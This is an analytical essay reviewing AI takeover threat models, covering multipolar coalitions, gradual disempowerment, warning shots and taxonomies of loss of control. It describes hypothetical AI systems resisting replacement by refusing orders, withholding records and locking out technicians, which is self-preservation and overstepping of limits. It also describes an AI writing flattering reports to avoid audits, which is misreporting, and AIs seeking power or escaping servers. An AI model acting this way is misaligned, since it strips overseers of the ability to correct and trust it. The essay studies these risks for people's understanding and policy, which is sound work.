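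In this version, catastrophe is more likely than in Bostrom's. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's map of his argument, states his thesis as the claim that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The gap between Before and After can't justify a figure that high by itself, because it shows only that the first real test will be a new situation, and people sometimes get new situations right. The rest of their confidence comes from believing that nobody is close to understanding these systems, because developers grow them through training rather than designing them part by part.

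### Several systems at once

Bostrom's condition about peers isn't met if rival laboratories stay close in capability. Suppose five systems from different developers become superhuman within the same six months. None can dominate the other four, but the five together might easily dominate humanity. Carlsmith notes that writers have paid much less attention to this case than to that of a single system. He is more optimistic about preventing one AI from gaining a decisive advantage than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from gaining one together.

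Sharing the gains weakens each system's incentive to take control. If the five systems split them equally, a prize worth 100 to a single ruler is worth 20 to each, so a system with a peaceful option worth 30 has no reason to join. But if it expects the other four to go ahead without it, its peaceful option may become worth nothing, and it then does better by joining. A coalition could therefore form within hours, after months without one, once each member believed that the others were about to act. Rivalry also makes waiting riskier, since another system may move first. A multipolar takeover can be as abrupt as the one Bostrom describes, but it is more likely to begin with a premature attempt.

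Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith's essay, doubts that a conflict would be between AIs and humanity. He argues that war is wasteful and that everyone with something to lose, including other AIs, would resist a would-be conqueror. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. If a war did break out, he would expect humans and AIs on both sides. He also points out that people who live among others with different values are seldom conquered because of that difference.

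Another commenter replied that the assumption of an easy takeover rules out these costs. Barnett responded that a takeover can be easy and still not be worth it, because peaceful trade may bring in nearly as much. The historical comparison gives his argument limited support, because people mostly live among others of roughly equal strength. Where societies have been very unequal, as the Spanish and the Aztecs were, the stronger side did not always prefer trade.

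### Can capability jump?

Under Bostrom's ratio, how fast a system would improve after the crossover depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system's ability grows. If improvement stays equally hard and effort grows in proportion to ability, ability grows exponentially. If difficulty also grows in proportion to ability, growth is only linear. Bostrom's belief that recalcitrance would fall is an estimate. *Superintelligence 6* calls the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book and offers the personal view that it does not hold.

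Yudkowsky and Soares reply that smooth growth can have abrupt effects. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, uses nuclear fission as an example. The chain reaction in a pile of uranium dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if each produces slightly more. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, an average of 0.99 new neutrons per neutron leaves practically none after 1,000 generations, while an average of 1.01 gives about 21 million.

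The example shows that a smooth curve is no guarantee of a smooth outcome. It does not show that AI has such a threshold, let alone where it is. But the case for an abrupt takeover can do without a jump in ability, since what matters is the moment when a system's strength passes that of the people and institutions defending against it. Critics have a good answer here too: if AI of roughly human ability exists for several years first, the defenders will have it as well, and the line will move. How much that helps depends on how quickly they can put it to use. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such rapid change would force decisions on a timescale far shorter than the one human institutions were built for. Even a takeoff lasting two years might then be abrupt. (A later section takes up the measured trends in capability.)

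### Does intelligence turn quickly into power?

The argument map of Bostrom's book lists as a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control the Earth's resources. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the step from superintelligence to such power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might have no more control over humans than elephants have over mice.

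Other critics stress how long physical projects take. The F-35 fighter needed about fifteen years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Drug researchers, however clever, have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. A better planner could reduce the delays caused by committees, budgets and contractor disputes. Experiments are harder to speed up, and simulation helps only where people already have good data.

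Defenders of the scenario reply that an AI need not build everything itself. It could earn money, pay people and use existing machines, which is why Bostrom's list includes economic skill. If a society had already given AI systems its factories and weapons, the slow part of the preparation would be done. A later section examines this combination of gradual handover and sudden takeover. The reply is persuasive about access to resources but less so about secrecy, because a takeover that requires more physical preparation gives auditors, suppliers and police more to notice. A system that needed four years of laboratory work and several thousand employees could still seize power suddenly at the end, but it would have to avoid suspicion throughout those four years.

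### Would failed attempts give warning?

Many people expect weaker systems to try to take control first and fail. Among many systems, the most reckless acts first, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 20 systems independently had a 10% chance of making a premature and visible attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be 88%. The inequality above also supports this expectation, since it implies that a system with poor peaceful options and little time should gamble. However, the calculation assumes that the systems act independently, and developers train their systems by similar methods, so if one is patient, the others may be too.

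People in AI governance call such events warning shots. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes them as events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence, often by causing harm short of catastrophe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticizes the term as circular in practice, because a warning shot is whatever event convinces the speaker. Someone who discounts each incident because it did no serious harm can keep doing so until an incident causes serious harm.

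Yudkowsky and Soares make the fullest case against relying on warnings in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any system that fails visibly is by definition not the kind they fear most, and its failure will have other explanations. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, companies could conclude that the real danger was bad people and that the world needed better AI to defend it. By August 2025, AI systems had already lied to testers and tried to escape from servers in laboratory settings, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the world's response as a collective shrug.

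They also doubt that developers would know how to respond to a clear warning. After a cabin fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and later crews reached the Moon. When an AI misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the fault this way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

These are good reasons to expect people to waste a warning, but a warning could still be useful. Under Carlsmith's conditions, a system that deliberately attempted a takeover and failed would have shown that it had the agency, motive and incentive to try and lacked only the strength to succeed, which is a large part of what people now dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. They cite the attacks of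 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

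## How could control pass to AI systems gradually, and would people stop it?

A gradual transfer of control may never include an attempt to seize power, so people cannot rely on a failed attempt as a warning. It could happen while nearly every AI system does the job its owner bought it for. Researchers have proposed several ways people might gradually lose influence, but they disagree about whether AI would need bad goals for this to happen and whether people would tolerate it.

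### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects machine learning to improve people's ability to win votes much more than their ability to inform voters, because it is trial and error on an enormous scale. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches, see how people respond, and keep those that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because the person helping him can't see whether they succeeded.

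Institutions judge themselves by measures that only stand in for what people want. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. The police chief wants to reduce reports to 400. Officers could prevent a third of the burglaries, or they could make reporting so tedious that only 40% of victims bother. Both methods produce the same figure, and the tedious forms are probably cheaper. An AI system that searches thousands of policies for the one that most reduces reports could find a similar method, and the chief might never understand why reports fell.

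Christiano expects the same in other institutions. Companies would increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Legislators would pass laws that seemed to solve problems. Investors who wanted to change the world with their wealth would have advisers who convinced them they had.

People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures, which Christiano thinks would work for a while. But as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to design the new measures, and they could judge that AI only by other measures. Human deliberation about what future to build would slowly lose its influence. There might be no point at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a time. Well-informed people could argue in good faith about whether the goals that AI systems were in effect pursuing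 were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

Governments and companies chased bad measures long before AI, and they have often corrected the worst ones. The argument therefore depends on AI making the problem worse faster than people can learn to measure what they care about. Christiano gives reasons to expect this but no data, and AI might also become good at the harder tasks, such as explaining Alice's record to Bob honestly. He offers the scenario as a description of what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. It is thus a story about misaligned AI, though the misalignment is mild. (In the second part of his post, systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown, which a later section discusses.)

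### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if developers solved that problem. Their argument starts from the premise that companies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting or taking their business elsewhere, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers and churches need people who will pay attention and pass their ideas on. An institution that treats people badly enough loses their labour, taxes, attention or consent, which weakens it.

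AI that can do what people do would remove this dependence on people. In the economy, companies would replace workers wherever AI was cheaper or better, and later let it decide what to make and where to invest. Wages would shrink as a share of income. A company that sold mainly to other automated companies would have little reason to care what households wanted.

Culture has so far depended on people to produce it and to survive its effects. Societies whose customs left them unable to feed or defend themselves tended to disappear, along with those customs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critical essay, calls this a great point. Once AI does the work, a group could adopt ideas that are terrible for people without falling behind its rivals. AI would also write more of what people read and provide more of their company, and some AI systems would exploit people's psychological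 weaknesses.

States have granted representation partly because they needed their citizens' money and service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens. AI systems could also advise politicians on which laws to pass, then draft and apply them. Today a government that wants to do something outrageous needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some may stall, resign or talk to a journalist. It would need far fewer officials if AI did their work.

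The economy, culture and the state can currently correct one another. If companies cut wages too far, voters can elect a government that redistributes income. If the government becomes oppressive, workers can strike and the press can attack it. But these corrections depend on human influence, which AI would weaken. Companies could spend their AI profits on lobbying and persuasion. People who got their opinions from AI might not object, and if they did, a government that no longer needed them could ignore their objections.

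People also need land, food and energy, and a society that no longer served them might put these to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### From wages to political weight

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how one part of this could work. A country has an income of 1,000, of which workers receive 600 as wages and the owners of capital receive 400. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. AI then doubles the country's income but cuts total wages to 200, while tax rates stay the same.

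| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Capital income | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on capital income (20%) | 80 | 360 |
| Total tax | 260 | 420 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government is now richer, so it isn't forced to treat people worse. Workers' take-home pay has fallen by 280 and tax revenue has risen by 160. The government could make up workers' loss in full by spending all the new revenue on them and raising the tax on capital income from 20% to about 27%. The owners of capital would still have far more than before.

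Workers now have less power to put pressure on the government, and the companies that own the AI have more. A general strike used to threaten at least 69% of government revenue, and in practice more, since factories earn little without workers. Now it threatens 14%. The AI companies supply most of the rest, and they can threaten to move their data centres abroad. If voters ask for a tax rate of 27% and the companies ask for 15%, the government has more to lose by refusing the companies. If the companies get their way, households have less money to give to parties and campaigns, so they have less influence over the next budget than over this one.

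It is doubtful that people would lose political influence just because they paid less tax, as long as elections still decided who governed. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and oil platforms. A loss of influence is much more plausible if AI replaces people in those jobs too, because the state would then lose several reasons to listen to them at about the same time.

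### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who wrote the paper with Kulveit, discussed it in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025. The interview's summary gives the paper's thesis, that people lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this the "Phase 2" problem. People would face it after succeeding in Phase 1, when they have to align AI and prevent its catastrophic misuse.

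*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this. According to the essay, the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among copies could drive those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. AI might produce most of the world's culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume. People harmed by that culture would visibly do badly, and others would avoid copying them.

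According to the essay, it is especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose out. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to reach an agreement, and if AI were aligned, they would have truthful advisers to warn them before they lost control. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

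Defenders of the thesis reply that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Property also depends on a state willing to enforce it. A family that loses its savings today can live on its wages, but could not if nobody paid wages. Leaders might also lose control, because the AI systems in a ministry might serve the ministry as an institution, leaving the minister to approve whatever they proposed. A leader might even accept this knowingly, if the bargain made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI took over only afterwards.

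Much of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. An AI system may be aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its developer wants and approves of. Millions of such systems could still produce social outcomes that nobody chose, much as drivers who all take the fastest route can cause a traffic jam. Some people use the word more broadly, for AI that reliably brings about what humanity would want on reflection. With such AI, there would be no gradual disempowerment, more or less by definition. The thesis therefore does not require AI that has hostile goals or seeks power, but it does require alignment to be narrow or incomplete.

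The essay argues that alignment probably wouldn't stay incomplete for long, because millions of superintelligent systems would work on the problem for years. They would either make progress or be so misaligned that the real danger was an ordinary AI takeover. This objection is reasonable, but it assumes that people would want the better-aligned systems once they existed, and the essay itself describes a world in which they might not. In that world, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt those companies' models for particular customers. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks. People who insist on truthful systems own less of the economy each year.

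If the essay is right that a few people would end up with power, this would not be an AI takeover, because humans would still make the most consequential decisions. But most citizens would have lost their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Why organisations keep handing over decisions

Managers might keep giving decisions to AI even if they disliked where this was leading. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, attribute this to competition. Suppose a freight company lets AI change its prices every minute, while its rival requires a manager to approve each change. The rival's prices are always out of date, so it loses customers and then takes the manager out of the process. Business now moves faster than anyone can follow, so both companies need more AI to keep up with each other. After a few years, neither employs anyone who knows how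 to price a route.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this self-reinforcing dependence. They compare its later stages to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. In their account, switching off the AI would eventually cut off people's livelihoods. Armed forces would also depend on AI, because a force without it would lose to one that had it. AI would gain power through many small decisions, each of which saved somebody time or money.

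As with the tax office described earlier, depending on AI means losing control only when people can no longer check or change what it decides. Competition doesn't always lead to that. Aviation regulators make every airline train its pilots to fly by hand, so no airline gains an advantage by dropping the training. A government could impose a similar rule on freight companies. Rival states have no regulator above them, so the argument that competition leads to a loss of control is stronger for armies than for businesses.

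The process could also be quick by historical standards. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" means slower than the standard takeover scenario, and that the process could still take only a few years.

### Harms that add up

A gradual path can also end in societal collapse rather than AI control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken a society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

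The decisive and accumulative cases differ in their causes as well as their speed. In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system can reach nearly every part of society, so the damage it causes spreads everywhere unchecked. In the accumulative case, many AI systems do local damage, each in its own part of the economy or the state. This damage spreads along particular connections, and problems from different places make one another worse.

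Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a 2040 scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake documents and videos are so common that people hardly know what to believe. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

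The cyberattack would be a disaster at any time, but a society with financial reserves and some trust in its institutions would have a better chance of recovering. The earlier harms in this story account for much of the damage because they remove that advantage. People can lose control this way without any AI system or anyone else gaining it, as in the cloud outage described earlier, though on a vastly larger scale.

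Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it is poor evidence that a shock could do permanent damage.

Her practical argument is better. One agency watches for cyberattacks, another tracks unemployment and a third deals with disinformation, so all three may miss the combined effect of these problems. She proposes that these agencies share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system, and that governments also supervise the most advanced AI centrally. She does not try to say how much accumulated damage would be too much, which the agencies would need to know.

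### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that control would pass so smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse. Societies, he says, also have feedback that works like a thermostat, in which people notice a harm, organise, and push back. In his view, scenarios that leave this out treat technology as the only actor and people as onlookers.

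This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, but they speed up the collapse. She also expects citizens to resist surveillance, and governments to respond with more of it. Christiano predicted populist campaigns for reform, but thought they would generally be badly aimed. He also predicted that states that slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily. Both writers foresaw resistance but assumed it would fail, and Jedlička is right that they say little about why.

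He describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe, so a false rumour can start a run that ruins a sound bank. Similarly, workers who blame AI for their redundancies may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Two hostile camps could then form: "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

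Institutions and feelings could also affect how control passes to AI. Early choices can bind later generations, as when the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies with the Gauge Act of 1846. Countries would adopt AI at different speeds, and Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly. Some people would grow attached to AI. He cites a controlled study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people would rebel against AI because they felt it was restricting their freedom.

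Several of these mechanisms could speed up a transfer of control. People who love their AI companions are likely to defend them, and early choices can lock in dependence as easily as safeguards. Together, the mechanisms are a good reason to expect a more uneven path than the gradual scenarios describe, but a weaker reason to expect that people would keep control in the end.

Jedlička's historical cases have the same limitation. They support his claim that people resist when a technology threatens their living, but their resistance mostly failed. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to protest against the mechanisation of their trade. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties, and the textile industry kept mechanising. In the Swing Riots, which Jedlička dates to 1830–1834,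 rural protesters destroyed threshing machines. He acknowledges that the direct impact of such movements was often short-lived.

He also mentions recent hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. The writers won limits on how studios may use AI because the studios still needed them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of need.

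A technological singularity is a supposed threshold after which AI advances explosively. Jedlička introduces the idea of a "social singularity", a break in the life of a society that happens because people expect this threshold, and which may come first. For example, if voters alarmed by forecasts for 2040 elected a government in 2031 that banned AI from public administration, the forecasts would have helped to prevent what they predicted.

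He allows for many other outcomes. Governments might crush a revolt and end up stronger, or people might ignore the warnings. Gradual disempowerment might go on much as its theorists describe for a long time, until unrest broke out with little warning. An idea that fits so many futures is hard to test, and Jedlička presents his framework as a way of widening the range of scenarios, with no claim to predict which one will happen. It does add something that the older cases lack. The Luddites were reacting to machines that already stood in the workshops, whereas people who fear what AI will do in ten years can act while they still have influence. (A later section discusses the resistance and the pauses in AI development of 2026.)

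### How long resistance would remain possible

The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance gets harder the longer people wait. In the tax-office example, ministers could have called back the retired officials in the second year, but could hardly have done so in the tenth.

The harm that people expect from continuing may also grow, but that is not enough to make them stop. Suppose they stop only when this expected harm is greater than what they would lose by stopping. In the first year, the expected harm is 1 and the loss from stopping is 5, so they continue. By the tenth year, the harm has risen to 20, but the loss has risen to 50, so they continue again. They would have done better to stop in the first year and lose 5 than to suffer a harm of 20 later, but stopping did not look worthwhile in either year. Rivalry between states increases the loss from stopping, since a country that gives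 up AI alone also risks losing a war.

This weakens one of the more hopeful arguments in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The essay suggests that people could mostly wait until the problem appears, because a slow process would give them time to understand it and AI to help them solve it. If everyone were losing out, everyone would also have a very strong incentive to act. These conditions would probably help people see H clearly and perhaps find easier ways out, but they would help less if C has grown because the necessary skills and institutions no longer exist.

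Governments facing a revolt have often fallen when their soldiers changed sides, as the Petrograd garrison did in the revolution of February 1917. Automated police would not have the reasons soldiers have had for doing this, such as relatives in the crowd or unpaid wages. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume a security apparatus strengthened by AI would prevent any revolution, and he thinks they pass over the possibility of conflict too quickly. Their assumption is plausible for a state that has fully automated its police and army, but it doesn't cover the years before that, when the people carrying out orders can still refuse them. Even so, human soldiers were never a reliable safeguard, and British troops helped suppress the Luddites.

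The decline of the British monarchy, the earlier example of a protracted transformation, suggests how the losing side might resist. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after trying to rule without Parliament. Later monarchs gave way more easily, in part because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. A transfer of control can therefore take centuries and still include violent attempts to reverse it, and a failed attempt may leave the losing side with less power than before.

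Strikes, elections and refusals to obey would work best against a transfer of control to AI while companies and governments still depended on people. They could stop depending on people years before most people saw any need for such measures. The kind of social singularity Jedlička describes would have its best chance of preserving human control if it came while they still did, when the case for acting would still rest mainly on forecasts.

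## What do the classification schemes for AI takeover separate?

Researchers have several schemes for classifying how control could pass to AI systems. The schemes share terms such as "sudden", "gradual" and "loss of control", but they use different criteria, so two schemes can classify the same event differently.

### How fast, how many and with what goals

A 2021 scheme compares seven takeover scenarios on three variables. *Speed* is whether AI capability jumps within a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest. *Polarity* is whether one system takes over or many do. *Alignment* is how the systems became misaligned. In this scheme, a system is outer misaligned if developers trained it towards the wrong objective, such as fewer reported crimes, and inner misaligned if it picked up some other goal, such as not getting shut down.

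| Scenario | Capability | Systems | Misalignment | How control passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Jumps | One | Outer or inner | One system becomes superintelligent and overpowers everyone |
| Flash economy | Jumps, over months | Many | Outer | Systems divide up industry, and states soon cannot do without them |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Grows steadily | Many | Outer, mild | People delegate until AI goals outweigh their own |
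| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Grows steadily | Many | Outer | Systems make the world look good to people, then seize the sensors |
| Production Web | Grows steadily | Many | Outer, severe | Automated companies maximise output and use up what people need to live |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Grows steadily | Many | Inner | Influence-seeking systems take over during a crisis |
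| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Grows steadily | One | Outer or inner | One system outspends its rivals on hardware and research, then defeats them |

Bostrom's is the best-known version of the "brain in a box" scenario. Christiano wrote the three "failure" scenarios, Kokotajlo wrote the last one in the table, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote the other two.

Speed in this scheme means the speed of takeoff, which is a poor guide to how fast control passes. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, capability grows steadily for years, and then people lose control suddenly when a shock sets off one automation failure after another. Of the five scenarios with steady growth, only the first part of *What failure looks like* does not end in a seizure of control.

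The scheme is more useful for showing what someone has to assume to believe each scenario. A brain in a box has to defeat the whole world starting from almost nothing, but the scenario doesn't require anyone to behave foolishly for long. The AI in the slower scenarios can be less capable, because people have already given it factories, money and drones. But these scenarios need a better explanation of why people carried on for years while things went wrong, and most of them rely on competition. Production Web requires the strongest competition of Critch's and Christiano's outer-misaligned scenarios with steady growth, because its systems pursue such a crude goal that the damage would be hard to miss. The belief that governments would act after a string of accidents is therefore a good reason to doubt Production Web, but not the brain in a box.

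### Whether the AI resists

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, distinguishes passive from active loss of control by what the AI does. Loss of control is passive when people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them. They may stop because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they trust the systems too much to try. Loss of control is active when the systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. The report further divides active cases by whether somebody designed or instructed the system to behave this way.

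The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), keeps the distinction but moves it to a footnote, and its section on loss of control covers only the active kind. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and work in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

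The *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s material on passive loss of control is in its section on human autonomy, which covers AI companions and people's habit of accepting automated advice. Most of the evidence there is about individuals. The report raises the possibility that these effects could add up across a whole society, but calls this highly speculative and notes that nobody has good methods for measuring it.

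This choice affects what researchers study. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They considered only active loss that no human intended. Within that, they considered only AI that seeks power, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is a sensible reason to start there, but their overall verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" (a rating of the evidence, not a probability) therefore does not cover passive loss. They list this exclusion among their limitations, but a policymaker who read only the verdict could easily miss it.

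A single definition of loss of control can cover both kinds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts cases where people cede control as well as cases where an AI undermines it.

### How the harm comes about

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions and lists precautions for most of the values a dimension can take. Two of the six risks are sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control.

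| Dimension | What it separates | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse from accident | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeding at something unwanted from AI failing at something wanted | Competent | Variable in the text, competent in the summary table |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the source | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent from several interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
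| Linearity | A direct chain of causes from feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved from harm to third parties | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Direct effects from knock-on effects | First-order | Variable in the text, first-order in the summary table |

As the table shows, Chin gives two different values for competency and for order in the gradual case. The discrepancy over competency affects which precautions developers should take. They should test what their systems can do if gradual loss always comes from AI that works well, but they also need to make the systems more reliable if it can come from AI that works badly. The text is more convincing on this point, since a ministry could come to depend on mediocre software as easily as on good software.

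Speed is not one of the seven dimensions and appears only in the names of the two risks. Sudden loss, as Chin describes it, mainly involves a single AI that competently carries out a plan. A system that followed such a plan for fifteen years would match that profile on every dimension, even though the loss would not be sudden. The entries for reach are also odd, because his example of sudden loss ends in human extinction, and most of the people who died would have had nothing to do with the AI.

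His precautions are more persuasive than the profiles. For sudden loss, they fall mostly to developers, who should halt work when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research. It is difficult for developers to prevent gradual loss in the same way, because the hazard is AI that does many jobs well, which is what people want from it. Most of the precautions against gradual loss therefore involve managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people can still meet their needs.

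### How bad it is, and whether people can undo it

Other schemes sort events by their consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). They used economic impact as a proxy for both, and derived three categories. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They say the boundaries are not exact and are meant to aid discussion.

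In these categories, severity and persistence rise together, so none covers a loss of control that does little harm but is almost impossible to reverse. Gradual disempowerment would look like this for much of its course. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead bases its taxonomy on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" in the 2026 definition. It notes that an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction, so the taxonomy can include a society that survives but can never change course.

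### One case, several answers

Suppose a government buys AI systems to compare bids for office furniture. The systems save money, and over eight years officials let them choose suppliers, sign contracts, and route fuel, food and medicine to the army and hospitals. By then forty systems are in use, all running one developer's model, and most of the purchasing staff have left. AI has improved steadily throughout. Ministers then order a switch to a rival product, and for a week the systems refuse. They keep signing contracts, withhold the supplier records that the new product needs, and lock out the technicians who come to install it.

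| Scheme | The eight years | The week |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables (2021) | Steady growth, many systems, alignment unknown | Outer or inner misalignment, depending on why the systems refuse |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Passive, so outside its section on loss of control | Active, if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Uuk and colleagues | Outside their scope | Loss of control only if the developer cannot steer the systems either |
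| Chin | Gradual: many agents, non-linear | Close to sudden, except that forty systems act |
| Stix and colleagues | No category: hard to reverse, little harm | Bounded, if supplies fail but the government recovers |

The schemes give different dates for the start of the trouble. Counting only active loss puts it in the final week, while Chin's description of gradual loss puts it years earlier. The point of no return, if there was one, may have come in year six, when the last officials who could buy fuel without the software retired, and an investigator who began with the refusal would miss it.

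Classification also depends on who must have lost control. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view. By their definition, there would be no loss of control if the developer could send an update that made all forty systems comply, even while hospitals waited for medicine. The ministers would disagree, particularly if the developer asked for a new ten-year contract before sending the update.

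It is unclear whether to count one system or forty. The 2021 scheme lists the similarity of the systems as another variable but doesn't classify by it. For the ministers, similarity probably matters more than their number, because forty copies of one model are likely to refuse together, whereas forty different products probably would not.

The refusal also doesn't reveal the systems' goals. If the developer trained them to keep deliveries on time, they may resist replacement because a switch would interrupt deliveries. That would be outer misalignment. If they learned to avoid being shut down, that would be inner misalignment. They might also be following an instruction to resist that the developer added to protect its contract, in which case the company is responsible.

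It is still unclear whether the government has suffered an AI takeover, which would require the systems to make the most consequential decisions. Buying fuel is not obviously one of those, but a cabinet that cannot move its army or supply its hospitals can carry out few of its other decisions.

### Four tests

The categories in a classification scheme should not overlap, and together they should cover all the cases. People should also be able to tell in advance which category their situation falls into, and the category should make a difference to what they ought to do. None of the schemes meets all four criteria.

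Active and passive loss overlap because one can lead to the other, as in the procurement case, and because both can happen at once. For example, a purchasing system might learn that cheerful monthly reports lead to fewer audits. If officials then stop checking because they trust the system, the loss is passive, but it is also active because the system encouraged that trust. The 2021 variables separate speed, number and goals, but a scenario can still change category partway through. Soft takeoff, for example, begins with many systems and ends with one in charge.

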